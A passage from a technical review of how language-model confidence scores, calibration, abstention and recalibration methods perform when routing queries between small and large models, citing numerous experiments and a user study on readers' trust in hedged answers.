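|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

Coverage now necessarily falls as the threshold rises. The gain is clear at a threshold of 0.5, uncertain at 0.75 and tiny at 0.9. When Moon compared the two methods at equal coverage, P(True) was not clearly better at choosing which questions to answer. Its advantage at 0.5 probably comes from answering more of the questions that were worth answering.

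The correction needs labelled questions that resemble the ones the system will face. Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, where the system answered too often at a threshold of 0.75 and scored below always abstaining. When the correction was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious but still beat the prompt at a threshold of 0.5. The number of labelled questions matters less than their similarity to the ones the system will face. In a separate test with OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat always abstaining, 200 were enough, and 2,540 improved the score only slightly more.

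Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 to decide when to answer, using prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But the request "Keep your reply to a few words" undid the training in both versions. At a threshold of 0.75, it raised the share of questions the first version answered from 1% to over 90%. A similar run on Qwen2.5-7B produced a model that scored better at 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining, so the failure may be specific to OLMo 3 or to the training set-up.

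All of these are small open models answering trivia questions, and the evidence for larger models is mixed. The frontier models in the open-rubric experiment abstained more as the penalty grew. But Moon reports that in RiskEval, a test from *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), abstention stayed nearly flat as the stated penalty changed, but that applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards improved their scores. Moon's own result is similar but uses a different confidence signal.

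Moon also cites *Causal Evidence that Language Models Use Confidence to Drive Behaviour* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), which found that large models abstained more as the threshold in their instructions rose, but didn't follow it exactly. GPT-4o, for example, abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. The paper still found that confidence predicted abstention and, in one model, had a causal effect on it.

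### Combining confidence, payoffs and principles in the prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve the model's decision whether to answer or abstain with a more elaborate prompt. The prompt asks for a confidence score, states the payoff for each outcome and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. Whenever the model abstained, the researchers made it give its best guess, so they could tell which abstentions had prevented an error and which had withheld a right answer.

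The table compares I-CALM with two other methods on PopQA. One only prompts the model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain. The other releases the answers with the highest stated confidence until coverage matches I-CALM's. Each cell gives coverage, then the share of released answers that were wrong.

| Model | "I don't know" prompt | Stated-confidence threshold | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0%, 22.0% | 56.4%, 32.3% | 56.4%, 35.5% |
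| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.4%, 32.5% | 70.6%, 33.0% | 70.6%, 32.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.2%, 12.1% | 44.7%, 57.1% | 44.7%, 51.5% |

Zong and colleagues report that the full I-CALM prompt improved the quality of abstention by 28.7% over a plain threshold on stated confidence. They measure quality as the share of errors the model withholds minus the share of right answers it withholds. The 28.7% is the average of three relative changes: a 78% gain for Llama, a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini.

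None of the models followed the announced payoffs either. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right earns $2p - 1$ on average, which exceeds the 0.4 for abstaining only if $p$ is above 0.7. A model that followed the payoffs should therefore get at most 30% of its answers wrong, but under I-CALM all three models got more than 30% wrong. Each would have earned more by always abstaining. With the simple "I don't know" prompt, GPT-5 mini did earn more than it would have by always abstaining, because it answered only the 29% of questions it was most likely to get right.

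Extreme payoffs make the mismatch more obvious. With a prompt that left out the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 points barely changed GPT-5 mini's error rate among released answers, which went from 41.8% to 42.5%. With the 100-point penalty, an answer is worthwhile only if it is more than 99.4% likely to be right. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points cut the error rate to 28.5%. No answer could earn more than 1 point, but the model still released about two thirds of the answers it could get right.

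The size of the abstention reward therefore had some effect here, but almost none in Moon's tests. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. The two studies used different models and prompts, so this remains a guess.

Removing the request for a confidence score also cut GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 25% and made its abstentions less well targeted. Having to state a number seems to keep the model from declining questions indiscriminately.

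### Similar sensitivity, different usefulness

Finished models also differ in how useful their confidence is for routing, even on the same task. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model then received the same request in a new conversation. The 300 requests ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, and each also appeared in two paraphrases.

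The last column of the table follows from the others and gives the accuracy of all predictions made with a confidence below 5.

| Model | ECE | Accuracy, all predictions | Share at confidence 5 | Accuracy at confidence 5 | Accuracy below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.017 | 95.7% | 85.4% | 98.3% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.048 | 93.0% | 65.2% | 96.4% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.095 | 88.9% | 87.0% | 89.8% | 83% |
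| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.216 | 80.0% | 79.1% | 76.3% | 94% |

Accepting only predictions at confidence 5 would keep most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions and remove more than half of its errors. The same filter would barely help with GPT-5.2, because 80% of its errors came with the highest confidence. Llama's most confident predictions were less accurate than the rest, so the filter would lower accuracy.

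Gondil attributes the last two results to poor calibration and recommends recalibrating GPT-5.2 before using its confidence for routing. But the main problem is ranking. Recalibration could map GPT-5.2's top score to 0.90 to match the accuracy of the predictions with that score, but those predictions would still be hardly more accurate than the full set.

Llama's predictions separated requests it would refuse from those it would answer. It scored 3.29 on a standard measure of this sensitivity, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 3.25, but lost accuracy because it predicted refusal far too often. A model can therefore have the information needed for a good prediction while its confidence in that prediction is useless to a router.

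These results concern a model's knowledge of its own behaviour, so they don't show which model is better calibrated on facts. They also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil's main analysis includes partial refusals, but when only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls to 56.8%, below Llama's 79.7%.

### What developers publish

Operators choosing between models would need results like these for their own tasks, but such results are hard to find. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is one of the few prominent benchmarks with a calibration figure. When Kalai and colleagues examined it in mid-2025, no model had reached 30% accuracy, and most had calibration errors above 70% because they were giving high confidence to answers that were mostly wrong. These figures are too old to describe the models of late 2026.

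Some developers now report scores that penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. This score gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one, so it tests the decision to answer or abstain only at a confidence threshold of 50%.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results for nine releases: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. They offer the list as an illustration, and it covers only seven developers, since OpenAI and Google each appear twice. OpenAI had earlier published calibration plots for GPT-4, but this was an exception, and later releases didn't include them.

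They argue for publishing calibration metrics mainly because it would take little work. Calculating one requires only a confidence score for each answer and whether the answer was right. Most benchmarks in these reports already mark answers right or wrong, because they use multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics or code. Developers could add a column to their results tables, and reviewers could treat a missing column as a flaw in the method, like leaving out basic training settings. Calibration is harder to measure for long free-form answers, because researchers haven't agreed on how to define correctness or confidence for them.

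They also argue that miscalibration affects research, because researchers use language models to grade other models, generate training data and select examples for labelling. Rankings can be biased if the grading model's confidence is wrong, and when a model that generates training data makes confident errors, models trained on its output may learn them.

The proposal is compatible with open rubrics, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, because it adds a measurement, whereas open rubrics change what the existing score rewards. For routing, operators would need a ranking measure such as AUROC as well as the calibration column. They would also need the exact prompt, because Moon's results show how much a single line in a prompt can change a model's behaviour.

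## Routing experiments: where confidence works and where it fails

A confidence-based router can be compared with two simple baselines, sending the same share of queries to the larger model at random and sending it every query. Random routing already raises accuracy whenever the larger model is better, so only a gain over random routing shows that the confidence signal is informative. Comparing the router with the larger model alone shows whether the router was worth building.

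### Two signals in one study

In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, Jourlin (2026) used HotpotQA to test two confidence signals in a system that builds a network of facts and answers questions. The system uses only models that run on one consumer graphics card.

The first signal was the model's stated confidence. Jourlin fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to reply in a fixed format that included a confidence field, and the model reported 0.95 every time. This constant score had an AUROC of 0.5, so no threshold could separate correct answers from errors. Jourlin thinks the model learned 0.95 as part of the format.

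The second signal was agreement, measured on a different model, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. The system sampled five answers to each of 500 questions and kept the majority answer if at least four matched. Otherwise, it sampled five more from a second model, GPT-OSS-20B. The table also shows two looser thresholds.

| System | Share escalated | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 alone, majority of five | 0% | 49.6% |
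| Escalate below 0.4 agreement | 11.8% | 51.4% |
| Escalate below 0.6 agreement | 29.8% | 54.4% |
| Escalate below 0.8 agreement | 45.4% | 55.2% |
| Escalate at random | 45% | 52.4% |
| Always pick the right model | – | 58.8% |

Routing on agreement beat random routing by 2.8 percentage points, and two repeat runs gave nearly the same accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the questions with the least agreement. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 escalated another 78 questions and gained 4 right answers, about as many as 78 random escalations would have gained.

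The two signals performed differently, but the comparison isn't fair because they came from different models and fine-tuning had made one of them constant. It does show that a model's confidence field can be useless while a signal computed from repeated answers works in the same pipeline.

Jourlin doesn't report how GPT-OSS would have done on all 500 questions. Accuracy under random routing lies on a straight line between the two models' accuracies, so the table implies that GPT-OSS alone would score about 55.8%, slightly above the cascade. The cascade would save money over GPT-OSS alone only if a GPT-OSS sample cost at least 1.8 times as much as a Phi-4 sample, which is doubtful because GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only part of its network for each token. The confidence signal was informative, but the router may not have been worth building for this pair of models.

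### Deciding when to reason at length

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested a design in which low confidence triggers step-by-step reasoning instead of a switch to a larger model. They compared four signals: stated confidence, P(True), perplexity and the margin, which is the gap in probability between the two most likely predictions. The tests used three models and seven sets of questions covering common sense, general knowledge, mathematics, science and logic.

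Each of 100 trials used a tenth of the questions to find the threshold that avoided the most reasoning while keeping accuracy within one point of always reasoning, then tested that threshold on the rest. The table shows the signal that avoided the most reasoning for each model. The accuracy of random selection can be calculated from the accuracy with and without reasoning.

| Model and signal | Accuracy, always reasoning | Accuracy, confidence | Share reasoned about | Accuracy, random at that share | Tokens saved per question |
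|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, margin | 79.9% | 79.1% | 68% | 71.7% | 65 of 483 |
| Qwen3-32B, P(True) | 83.8% | 82.8% | 74% | 79.6% | 171 of 879 |
| Qwen3-8B, P(True) | 79.1% | 78.4% | 91% | 77.1% | 87 of 1,265 |

The last column shows the saving as a percentage of the tokens the model would save by never reasoning. GPT-OSS skipped reasoning on a third of the questions but saved only 13% of those tokens. The questions it had high confidence on were probably also the ones that needed the least reasoning, so counting skipped questions overstates the saving.

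Routing by stated confidence saved almost no tokens (fewer than four per question). To stay within one point of full accuracy, each model had to reason about at least 98.9% of the questions.

None of the other signals worked on every model. The margin was among the best signals for GPT-OSS but saved nothing on either Qwen model. On Qwen3-32B, its values fell into a narrow range, the same saturation problem as before. P(True) worked best on Qwen3-32B but often did worse than random selection on GPT-OSS. An operator who chose a signal based on another model's results could therefore route queries worse than random selection would.

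The savings also depended on the task. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that need some inference, the two larger models matched their full-reasoning accuracy with 30–50% fewer tokens. On GSM8K, direct answers were wrong so often that the models could seldom skip the reasoning.

Most routing errors came from too much caution. Qwen3-32B reasoned on 44% of all questions even though its direct answer was already right. On only 1.3% of questions, it kept a wrong direct answer that reasoning would have corrected. With a perfect signal, it would have reasoned on about 32% of the questions and gained four points of accuracy.

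### Across tasks and languages

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested ordinary small-to-large cascades with three pairs of models: Qwen3 (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion). Each pair answered the same multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They again used the margin as the confidence signal.

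They also measured how well low confidence identified errors that the larger model would correct. This measure is more relevant to routing than ordinary AUROC, because escalating a question that both models get wrong does not improve accuracy. In the table, the ranges cover the three pairs, and the gain is the accuracy advantage over random routing when half the questions are escalated.

| Task | Small models' accuracy | Larger models' accuracy | Average AUROC for correctable errors | Gain over random |
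|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 37–49% | 63–74% | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 points |
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 54–75% | 83–86% | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 points |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | 15–21% | 24–29% | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 points |

Routing by confidence beat random routing for every pair on the first two tasks. On knowledge and reasoning, it beat random routing only for Llama, and only by about a point.

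On that third task, the larger models corrected 15–18% of all answers, so some errors were worth escalating, but the small models' confidence didn't identify them. Even on the fifth of questions where they were most confident, the small models got 63–86% wrong. Both models in a pair failed on about two thirds of the questions, compared with 21–28% on reading comprehension, so low confidence, even when justified, often sends the larger model questions it can't answer.

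The models had to choose an option immediately, with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off, and the small ones got few questions right. So the result may be due more to weak models facing hard questions than to reasoning tasks in general. It still matters to an operator who plans to put a very small model at the front of a cascade.

A single threshold for all languages also escalated questions in some languages more often than in others. With half of all questions escalated, the gap between the most and least escalated languages ranged from 3 to 30 percentage points. English had the lowest escalation rate in five of the nine combinations of task and model pair, and averaged 44%.

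Hossen and colleagues compared this with a rule that escalates the least confident half within each language. Overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable in seven of the nine combinations and differed by less than one percentage point in the other two. The per-language rule raised average accuracy in English from 61.1% to 62.5% and lowered it in the other three languages by 0.3 to 0.6 points. An operator can therefore give every language the same access to the larger model with little loss of accuracy. But equal access did not consistently narrow the accuracy gap between languages.

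The savings shrank as the router escalated more questions. At 25% escalation, the cascades took 28–58% less time than sending everything to the larger model. At 50%, they took 1–32% less time, and one combination used slightly more energy than the larger model alone. The small model has to process every question first, and the router sometimes selected long inputs, which take the most computation to process again. When the two models are this close in size, heavy escalation can eliminate the savings.

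### Simple scores against trained routers

An operator could also train a separate model to predict which queries need the larger model. Such a router can choose before any model has answered, which avoids running the small model on escalated queries, but it has to judge difficulty from the question alone. *Optimising Calls to Large Language Models with Uncertainty-Based Two-Tier Selection* (Ramirez, Birch and Titov, 2024) compared trained routers with simple confidence measures, including the margin. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, it found that the simple measures route hard queries effectively compared with trained routers.

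Later experiments mostly support this. Bouchard compared five scores computed directly from token probabilities with four that a small statistical model learned from labelled answers. Two of the learned scores combine the first five, and the other two use embeddings (numerical representations) of the question and answer. In each pair, one score predicts whether the current answer is right, and the other predicts how much the next model would improve on it.

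The eight models ranged from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o and included the newer GPT-OSS-20B and MiniMax-M2.7. Bouchard used half of the questions to choose the models and thresholds and the other half to test them. The table shows how far a two-model cascade exceeded the best single model for the same money, in percentage points averaged over a range of budgets.

| Benchmark | Best simple score | Best learned combination of simple scores | Best learned score from embeddings |
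|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 3.90 | 2.33 |
| TriviaQA | 6.50 | 6.62 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 7.79 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.09 | 6.48 | 7.32 |

A simple score was best on two of the five benchmarks and a learned score on the other three. The best simple score overall, which measures how concentrated the token probabilities are, gained an average of 5.54 points, compared with 5.58 for the best learned score. Learning therefore added almost nothing on average, but it helped on some tasks, so an operator with labelled data could test both.

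These gains are also more convincing than a gain over random routing, because the baseline is the best single model within the budget. The simple scores also come with the answer, so they require no extra computation.

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, compared a confidence cascade with a trained router. They used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on five tests of programming, mathematics, science and general knowledge. The router came from RouteLLM, a widely used set of routers, and had learned which queries to send to the stronger model from people's or models' preferences between pairs of answers. The cascade did better on all five tests, partly because it could use the small model's answer and the router could not.

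Guo and colleagues got good results by combining a trained router with a confidence check. In their RouteNLP system, the router first picks one of four models, ranging from a small classifier to GPT-4-Turbo, and the confidence check can then pass the query up to the next model. On six business tasks, the system kept 97.1% of GPT-4-Turbo's quality at 15.9% of its cost. Without the confidence check, quality fell to 95.2% and cost to 13.4%. So the trained router accounted for most of the saving, while the confidence check added nearly two points of quality and raised the cost by about a fifth.

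RouteLLM's router kept 96.9% of the quality at 24.6% of the cost on the same tasks. But RouteNLP had also improved its cheaper models by training them on examples like those they had failed. Without that training, RouteNLP kept 96.1% of the quality at 20.3% of the cost, which is cheaper than RouteLLM but slightly worse.

None of these comparisons took the confidence signal from a 2026 flagship model, and several of those models no longer provide token probabilities. But a cascade needs token probabilities only from its cheap model, which can be an open model running on the operator's own hardware.

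### How many models a cascade needs

Bouchard tested whether longer cascades improve accuracy by letting the search choose sequences of up to five models, with the thresholds optimised for each budget. The longer cascades failed to improve average test accuracy over two-model cascades in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points.

Choosing good thresholds wasn't the main obstacle. Bouchard proves that, for a fixed sequence of models, the best thresholds make the accuracy gained per unit of extra cost the same at every stage, measured on queries right at the threshold. If one stage gained more per unit of cost, the operator could escalate more queries there and fewer elsewhere, and get higher accuracy for the same money. A search based on this condition came within 0.12 points of the result from trying every possible threshold.

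Overfitting explains part of the disappointing result. The search often picked three models because they did slightly better on the questions used for selection, but that advantage vanished on new questions. Still, a third model added less than a point even when selection and testing used the same questions.

The confidence scores were the larger limitation. In the cascades the search selected, the first model's scores had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.80. In Bouchard's simulations with artificial scores at an AUROC of 0.9, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. That gain disappeared when the scores mostly reflected shared difficulty. An operator with a working pair of models would therefore probably gain more from a better confidence signal than from a third model.

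### Recalibration

The easiest fix is to correct the model's confidence scores without changing the model. Suppose an operator has 200 labelled answers. The model gave 100 of them a confidence of 0.99, and 90 are right. It gave the other 100 a confidence of 0.90, and 60 are right. The model is overconfident by 0.09 in the first group and 0.30 in the second.

Both standard corrections work on the log-odds of the confidence, $z = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is 4.60 for 0.99 and 2.20 for 0.90. Temperature scaling divides $z$ by one constant:

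$$c' = \sigma(z/T), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The operator picks the $T$ that gives the labelled outcomes the highest probability. Here that is about 2.61, which turns 0.99 into 0.85 and 0.90 into 0.70. The average gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 0.195 to 0.073, but because a single $T$ can't match both groups, the first is now underconfident and the second is still overconfident.

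Platt scaling has two constants:

$$c' = \sigma(az + b).$$

With two groups, it can match both exactly. The log-odds of the observed accuracies are 2.20 for 0.90 and 0.41 for 0.60, so

$$a = \frac{2.197 - 0.405}{4.595 - 2.197} = 0.747, \qquad b = 0.405 - 0.747 \times 2.197 = -1.24.$$

The corrected scores are 0.90 and 0.60. Real data has many distinct scores, so the fit is only approximate, and a computer finds $a$ and $b$ by the same criterion.

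As in the 1,000-query example, the correction lets the operator set the threshold from the costs of errors and escalations, but it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. (Temperature scaling over more than two options can change the order slightly, because it depends on all the options' probabilities.)

Yet Hao and colleagues found that recalibration improved their cascades on all five language tests, at every level of escalation. This is possible because their router compares the two models' confidence. It recalibrates both models, groups queries by the small model's confidence, and escalates the groups in which the large model's average confidence exceeds the small model's by the most. Recalibrating the models separately can change that difference without changing how either model ranks the queries by confidence.

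For example, suppose the small model's confidence averages 0.90 and the large model's 0.95 in one group of queries, and the averages are 0.92 and 0.99 in another. The second group has the larger difference in raw scores, 0.07 against 0.05. But if the models' real accuracies are 0.50 and 0.75 in the first group and 0.80 and 0.90 in the second, escalation gains 25 points in the first group and only 10 in the second. The first group should therefore have priority for the large model, which an operator could see by recalibrating the scores. An operator who has run both models on labelled queries could also count their right answers in each group and skip the confidence step.

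The researchers scored each cascade by the share of the accuracy gap between the models that it closes, averaged over all levels of escalation. Random routing scores 0.5. Their cascades scored about 0.70 on MMLU, 0.69 on a set of Python exercises and 0.75 on GSM8K. Three recalibration methods gave nearly the same figures, so an operator's choice among them seems to matter little.

On MMLU, recalibration halved the small model's ECE from 0.183 to 0.090, which is still a large error if the confidence score is read as a probability. On ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, it cut an image classifier's ECE from 0.262 to 0.030.

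Recalibration needs labels, and a small labelled sample gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If 60 of a group's 100 labelled answers are right, the group's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Recalibration also needs new queries that resemble the labelled ones, as Moon's failed transfer between two sets of trivia questions showed. Hao and colleagues also tested their method on changed data. Their cascade still clearly beat random routing on an adversarial version of MMLU, but on heavily distorted photographs its score fell from 0.80 to between 0.54 and 0.64, losing most of its advantage over random routing.

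### Agreement and semantic entropy

Recalibration can't help when the scores are tied, as when a model reports 0.95 every time. The operator can get new information by checking how often repeated samples agree.

So can semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). It usually relies on a second model to judge whether two answers imply each other and so belong in the same group. If group $k$ has a share $p_k$ of the probability, then

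$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Low entropy means high confidence. Unlike agreement, entropy depends on how the minority answers are spread. If six of ten samples give one answer and the other four share a second answer, agreement is 0.6 and entropy is 0.67. If the other four all give different answers, agreement is still 0.6 but entropy is 1.23. A router using entropy would escalate the second case first.

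Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that semantic entropy detected false answers better than P(True) in earlier studies, but they left it out of their own experiment because of the cost of sampling. That cost limits both measures. Suppose a small-model answer costs 1, a large-model answer costs $R$, the system draws $k$ samples and it escalates a share $e$ of the queries. The cascade is cheaper than always using the large model only if

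$$k + eR < R, \qquad\text{or}\qquad R > \frac{k}{1-e}.$$

With five samples and 45% escalation, the large model must cost more than nine times as much as the small one for routing to save money. Many pairs of commercial models meet this condition, but pairs of similar size don't. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repeated sampling by predicting semantic entropy from a model's internal activations, which customers of a hosted model can't access.

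The other limit is that all the samples can agree on a wrong answer. Jourlin sampled five answers from GPT-OSS to each of 181 questions that the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had consistently got wrong.

| Agreement among five answers | Questions | Majority answer right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 84 | 21% |
| From 0.4 to below 0.8 | 74 | 31% |
| Below 0.4 | 23 | 4% |

The models agreed strongly on almost half of the questions, and about four in five of those majority answers were wrong. Jourlin calls this an agreement paradox and takes strong consensus as a sign of collective hallucination. That conclusion is too strong, because the questions were selected for being hard, which removed most of the cases in which the models agree on a right answer. On the full set of 500 questions, low agreement was a useful reason to escalate.

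The finding shows that an agreement filter lets through wrong answers that a model gives consistently. Post-training can make this worse. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, the performance of semantic entropy fell to chance on post-trained models.

A different model might not share the error. On the 181 hard questions, at least one of GPT-OSS's five samples was right in 33% of cases. When Jourlin added five samples each from two versions of Phi-4, the figure rose to 46%. Some of that increase comes from having fifteen attempts instead of five, and a system also needs a way to recognise the right answer. In a related test on the full 500 questions, adding a majority vote among eight models to the fine-tuned one gave 44.6% accuracy, less than a single answer from Phi-4.

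### Conformal thresholds

Recalibration estimates how accurate the answers are at each score. Conformal methods skip that step and choose a threshold that limits how often the system accepts a wrong answer. The version that fits routing works as follows:

1. The operator collects labelled queries, for example 500, and sets a limit, for example that accepted wrong answers may make up at most 5% of all queries.
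2. The operator lowers the threshold from the top and counts how many of the 500 answers are both above it and wrong.
3. The threshold stops at the last value where that count is no more than 24.

The number 24 comes from counting the next query as one more possible error. If new queries come from the same source as the labelled ones, the next query is equally likely to be any of the 501. The chance that it is an accepted error is at most $(24+1)/501 = 4.99\%$.

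This argument holds even if the scores are uncalibrated. If the scores are bad, the threshold is high and the system escalates more. In the 1,000-query example, 6% of all queries were errors with the highest score. About 30 of 500 labelled answers would be both wrong and scored that high, so no threshold would meet the limit and the system would have to escalate everything.

The 5% limit is also measured over all queries, not just accepted ones. If the router accepts half of the queries, up to 10% of the accepted answers can be wrong without exceeding the limit.

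The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the labelled and new queries could trade places without changing the probabilities. This assumption fails if customers start asking about a new product, if the labelled queries came from one season and the new ones from another, or if the developer updates the model.

RouteNLP's procedure doesn't give this guarantee by itself, but Guo and colleagues' measurements still help estimate how many labels such a threshold needs.

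| Labelled examples per task and model | Rate of accepted inadequate answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.2% | 3.4–14.4% |
| 250 | 5.8% | 3.4–9.6% |
| 500 | 4.2% | 2.5–6.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 2.7–5.5% |

Even with 1,000 examples, the interval extends past the 5% target. Each combination of task and model also needs its own set of labels, so the total adds up. The system's higher error rate in a different domain is an example of what happens when exchangeability fails. In an eight-week trial at a company's customer-service division, weekly refitting kept the error rate at 4.8%.

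### Confidence tokens

A developer can also train a model to signal its confidence. One way is to reward the model for stating calibrated confidence as a number. Self-REF, the method introduced in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2025), instead adds two tokens to the model's vocabulary, one meaning "confident" and one meaning "unconfident".

The model first answers training questions with known answers. The developer appends the confident token to each right answer and the unconfident token to each wrong one, then fine-tunes the model on the results. The training loss excludes the text of the wrong answers, so the model learns to flag them without learning to produce them.

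After training, the model produces one of the two tokens at the end of each answer. The system reads both probabilities and computes

$$c = \frac{P(\text{confident})}{P(\text{confident}) + P(\text{unconfident})}.$$

A router compares $c$ with a threshold. Generating $c$ adds one token per answer, far less than repeated sampling adds. Chuang and colleagues found that routing on $c$ worked better than routing on either stated confidence or ordinary token probabilities.

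The method resembles P(True), except that the model is trained to make this judgement using its own labelled answers. It can therefore learn to flag an error that the model repeats in every sample, if the training data included similar errors. On questions unlike the training data, it may do no better than measuring agreement between samples. In experiments by Yax and colleagues, trained confidence on unfamiliar topics tracked the consistency of the model's answers more than their accuracy.

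Self-REF requires fine-tuning the model and reading its token probabilities, so an operator can apply it to an open model but usually not to a hosted one. The labels are based on one version of the model's answers, so if later training changes which questions the model gets right, the developer has to collect and mark new answers and train the confidence tokens again.

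## Studies of use: people and deployed systems that act on confidence

People who read a model's answer also make a routing decision when they choose whether to act on it or check it first. The escalation rule applies to them, with $p_1$ as the chance that the answer is right and $p_2$ as the chance that a check would give a right one. For example, the customer with the opened headset could phone the shop before sending it back. But most readers never see a confidence score, so they have to estimate $p_1$ from the text.

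### How well readers judge an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how good these estimates are. The study gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions.

In the first experiment, participants read the model's ordinary explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they took from token probabilities on the multiple-choice questions and from P(True) on the trivia questions. In the second experiment, other participants read explanations that the model had written to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of its actual confidence. The researchers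 kept only the estimates where the wording matched the model's confidence. This simulates a system that hedges when its confidence is low.

| Model | ECE: model | ECE: readers | ECE: readers, matched wording | AUROC: model | AUROC: readers | AUROC: readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
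| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Readers given ordinary explanations could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The models' own confidence separated the two much more accurately, so the explanations left out information that a router's operator could have used.

Readers of the multiple-choice answers were also overconfident. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions from every level of model confidence, which can make a set harder than usual. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the selected questions right, compared with 63% of the full test. But PaLM 2 did about equally well on the selected questions (50%) and the full test (51%), and its readers had the largest calibration error.

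Matched wording closed between a third and two thirds of the AUROC gap between readers and models. This probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the confidence levels for each wording on the same data they used to measure the improvement. For GPT-3.5's readers, AUROC was 0.694 with the chosen levels and 0.649 averaged over all the levels they tried, both better than the 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

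Longer explanations raised readers' estimates that an answer was correct, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for statements that gave only an answer and a level of certainty, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic weren't reliably better at judging the answers.

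Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but their own alternatives were no better, so in the escalation rule $p_2$ was no higher than $p_1$. A warning is useful only to readers who can look the answer up or ask someone who knows.

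### When wording stops matching accuracy

Zhou and colleagues had participants play a game in which an AI agent called Marvin answered questions about the capitals of little-known countries. Participants could either rely on Marvin's answer or say they would look it up later. In the first experiment, 25 people saw only the opening words of Marvin's replies to 106 questions.

Readers relied on answers with emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time and on answers with hedged openings about 10% of the time. They relied on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", about as often as on emphatic ones, so they took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. This matters because models rarely hedge unless asked. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models from 2023 ordinary prompts, only 5% of the replies expressed any certainty or doubt. One reason may be that reward models are biased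 against hedging.

The next experiments gave participants feedback over 50 rounds, with 25 new people in each of three conditions. Participants earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and earned nothing for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. When Marvin's wording always matched its accuracy, participants made the right choice 97% of the time.

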